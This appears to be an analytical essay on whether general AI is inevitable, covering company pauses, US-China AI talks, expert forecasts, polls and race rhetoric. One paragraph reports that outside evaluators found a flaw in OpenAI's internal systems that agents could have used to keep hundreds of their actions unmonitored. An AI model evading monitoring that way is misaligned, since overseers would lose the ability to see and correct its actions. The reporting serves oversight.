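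Three of the leading rivals publicly favoured a slower pace, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would not do if they were being honest. But it is easy to praise restraint without practising it, as the experiments on communication showed. The promise to admit evaluators means more, because keeping it is a burden and outsiders can see whether a company does. Coordinating the pace is harder, because the companies would have to agree on what to measure and American competition law makes rivals wary of agreeing to hold back a product.

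Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took part in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified the fixes. Outside evaluators with this kind of access could also tell rivals whether a paused training run had really stopped, without revealing how the model works. Nobody has yet asked them to do so as part of an agreement between companies.

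The closest thing to a joint agreement so far is the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not limit how fast or how far the companies may develop AI. For anyone who wants a pause, its most useful part may be the auditors, who could later check whether the companies were complying with one.

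### Washington and Beijing

The companies' calls for a slower pace had little effect on the president. Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later, around the signing of the accord, he vowed never to stifle AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The belief that rivals won't stop has directly shaped US policy. This does not show that the belief is true, because Trump has not offered China a joint limit and been refused.

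Congress could act without the president only by overriding his veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Members have made proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which lawmakers introduced in July and Rep. Ted Lieu's office has publicised.

When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. The government learned of the delay from the company, so it was not yet in a position to supervise a pause.

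Trump has been more willing to talk with China. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

The White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement suggests that the two countries plan to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense, or any limit on what their companies may build.

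On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met again in Shenzhen, during a summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would keep competing.

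This is modest, but some of it would be useful in a treaty. Two countries can't agree to stop at a given level of danger unless they measure danger in roughly the same way, so shared tests are a sensible first step. An incident channel could also help after an accident, when each government might otherwise suspect the other of an attack, as the players in RAND's exercise did.

The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the superpowers agreed in June 1963 to set up, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. They didn't sign a treaty limiting their missiles until 1972.

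## Surveys, forecasts and the effect of believing in inevitability

If Washington and Beijing took as long to agree a treaty on AI as the superpowers took to get from a hotline to a treaty limiting their missiles, they would sign it in about 2035. Whether that would be soon enough depends on when general AI would otherwise arrive. Surveys of experts help to estimate that date, but they are much less useful for judging whether anyone could prevent general AI, mainly because of the questions the organisers ask.

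### Forecasts that assume no interruption

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. It asks researchers who have published in leading AI journals and conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher standard than general AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) instructed them to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

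A worldwide ban on AI research could well count as a major negative disruption, so a respondent who expected one might leave it out of the estimate. Even someone certain that governments would ban general AI next year could answer "2042" without contradiction. The answers therefore show only how long the researchers think general AI would take if progress continued, not whether it will continue. People repeating the forecast can easily drop this condition, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* keeps it in its summary of the 2023 results, where the forecast of machines outperforming humans at every task begins with the words "If science continues undisrupted".

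AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but conducted it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They gave machines an even chance of reaching the standard by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The largest change was the twelve-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. An estimate that can move that far in about a year is a poor basis for certainty, although every change so far has been toward an earlier date.

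The answers also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. It should not be later, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason for the gap. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions. By that method, the median expert gave full automation a 20 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

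*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other weaknesses of such surveys. People who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, and nobody has a track record of predicting general AI. Experts disagree even about narrower achievements. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. A single event can't refute a forecast of 30 per cent, and one could argue that a human and an AI working together don't count.

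### What an 80 per cent chance leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is closer to the question of inevitability. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that general AI exists. The system would have to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

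The median answer was 80 per cent for both groups. Assuming it happens, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The institute did not tell the panel to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so forecasters should have allowed for wars and bans. The forecast does not break down the remaining 20 per cent, which might include a lasting ban, a catastrophe like the one Harris described or an unsolved technical obstacle. It also includes cases where general AI exists but doesn't meet the definition, perhaps because a government keeps it secret, because it costs six times as much as a person, or because it has killed everyone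 and no panel is left to agree that it qualifies.

The median panellist therefore seems to give permanent, successful restraint less than a 20 per cent chance, perhaps much less. But the other 80 per cent includes futures in which restraint succeeds temporarily. If a treaty delayed general AI from 2035 to 2070, the panel's prediction would still come true, and people would have had 35 more years to prepare.

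Forecasting what a panel will agree on also differs from forecasting AI itself. In comments on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, readers objected that the institute had blurred the two in an earlier report. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, but the institute had presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording. The 80 per cent, by contrast, is a real probability, but it is the probability that experts will agree, and they may go on disagreeing for years after general AI arrives. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian) reports that 22.3 per cent of them thought general AI already existed. Only 3.9 per cent, or four people, thought nobody could build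 it.

The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes on this measure. If the panel is similarly cautious about general AI, governments have less time than its median date suggests.

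Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of when general AI will arrive would not show whether a policy could work. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of general AI by 2050 at 40 per cent, and both see a 25 per cent chance of a treaty between the United States and China. One thinks the treaty would achieve nothing, so she puts the chance at 40 per cent with or without it. The other puts the chance at 4 per cent with the treaty and 52 per cent without it. Their overall forecasts are the same, but they disagree about inevitability. To detect this disagreement, a forecasting platform would have to ask for the chance of general AI with and without a treaty. It would also have to define the treaty precisely enough for someone to judge later whether it existed, by naming the parties, the limit on compute and whether inspectors could check it.

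### Whether people want AI to slow down

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34 per cent said that faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 per cent, as Portfolio notes. Nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced systems, but the sample of 103 gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing frontier development or stopping it completely.

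These answers fit Barnett's view that people keep developing AI because they judge its risks and benefits differently from its critics. If researchers were all trapped in a race they privately hated, few would want it to go faster. However, most respondents don't run AI companies, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The American public is more cautious. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute released that October, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for roughly that policy, so Gallup's result is better evidence.

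NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, favours regulation. The figure combines two different wishes, and would include someone who only wants labels on AI-generated pictures. More interestingly, 65 per cent thought American companies should pace their development even if China wouldn't agree to do the same. If those answers are sincere, most Americans reject the argument from competition, at least in a poll, where their answer has no consequences for them.

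Polls about danger are more common, but they are a poor substitute. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely to escape human control. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026) (in Urdu) reports that 63 per cent of the 2,064 adults Politico polled in September 2026 thought AI could end humanity. People can think something could happen without thinking it likely, so the two polls don't show that fear has grown.

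A person can want AI to slow down and still think nobody can slow it, but none of these questions separates the two views. The distinction matters because people who think a cause is hopeless seldom campaign for it or vote on it. A legislator who sees only polls on what people want may also overestimate how many would punish inaction.

### How talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the risks of a race from the risks of race rhetoric, which can do harm even when nobody is racing. A government that believes it is in a race is less willing to consult or to work with foreign researchers. Its rivals hear the same talk and decide to hurry. The race then becomes real, and everyone has a reason to cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

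In the worked game from the theory of races, belief in a race can cause one only if restraint was possible to begin with. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose that two governments each put that likelihood at 50 per cent, and that a year of speeches about inevitability lowers their estimates to 30 per cent. Both now race, although neither has changed its mind about the danger or the prize. At a 5 per cent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would have raced whatever they had heard.

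The Cold War missile build-up is a partial precedent. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had only a handful, and the United States was ahead. The United States deployed about a thousand by 1967, and the Soviet Union later built even more. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the mistaken claim was at most one cause of the build-up.

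### Inevitability as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more concerned about resignation at home. It argued in 2025 that talk of general AI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about the technology, on the assumption that if one company doesn't build it, another will. In its view, this gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI that already affects their citizens, and it keeps investors paying for data centres. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as AI companies' advertising, because both make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

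Such warnings may well have encouraged some people to race, but the events of 2026 suggest they were more than advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work partly because they worried about losing control, and the same worry led employees of several AI companies to sign an open letter asking for a slower pace.

AI Now also gives an example of a belief that was not self-fulfilling. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI. Its supporters hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field, so they accepted versions of both main arguments for inevitability. The programme failed anyway. Belief in a technology can attract money for computers and researchers without ensuring that the methods work. AI Now thinks today's methods may fail too, and cites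 a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. In the later Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent thought that general AI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how investors can sustain a belief for longer than that. Ordinary hype surrounds a product that soon succeeds or disappoints. In what Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype, the promise is to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check it now. Company leaders can say general AI is close when they want quick investment and light regulation, and distant when someone asks for results. Visible progress in chatbots makes the larger promise more believable, which attracts more money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then a record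 for a private technology start-up. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that deep hype makes the future look unavoidable and resistance futile, and so narrows what politicians will consider.

The paper's argument about investment is convincing. Frontier AI needs enormous funding years before the profits, and few people would invest if they expected the technology to fail. But the paper interprets public statements and doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's investment or vote. It also treats both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as contributing to hype, so very little a developer could say would count against the theory. And it describes general AI as technically infeasible, which is harder to defend now than in 2025.

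Psychologists have tested a related idea outside AI. In a 2012 paper, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had people read about a proposal to lower speed limits in cities. People who read that the change would definitely happen were more favourable to it than a comparison group, while people who read that it would probably happen were less favourable. They seem to have accepted the change when they thought it was unavoidable and resisted it when they thought it could still be stopped. If the same is true of general AI, calling it certain would weaken opposition and calling it likely might strengthen it, but that is a lot to infer from a small study of speed limits. A direct test would give some people an article that calls general AI inevitable and others the same article without that claim, and then compare their support for regulation.

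### Why a convenient belief may still be true

Believers in inevitability can accept much of this and keep their conclusion, because a prediction can be true even if the people making it profit when others believe it. Critics of the laboratories point to such motives. For example, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that doomsday stories help the laboratories recruit. He may be right, but the motive is only a reason to give less weight to what the laboratories say and to look for independent evidence. Forecasters with no AI company to promote are a better source, and the superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent as the experts.

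A forecast is harder to interpret if people's expectations affect the outcome. If two governments race only because each expects the other to, a forecaster could correctly predict the race without showing that it was unavoidable.
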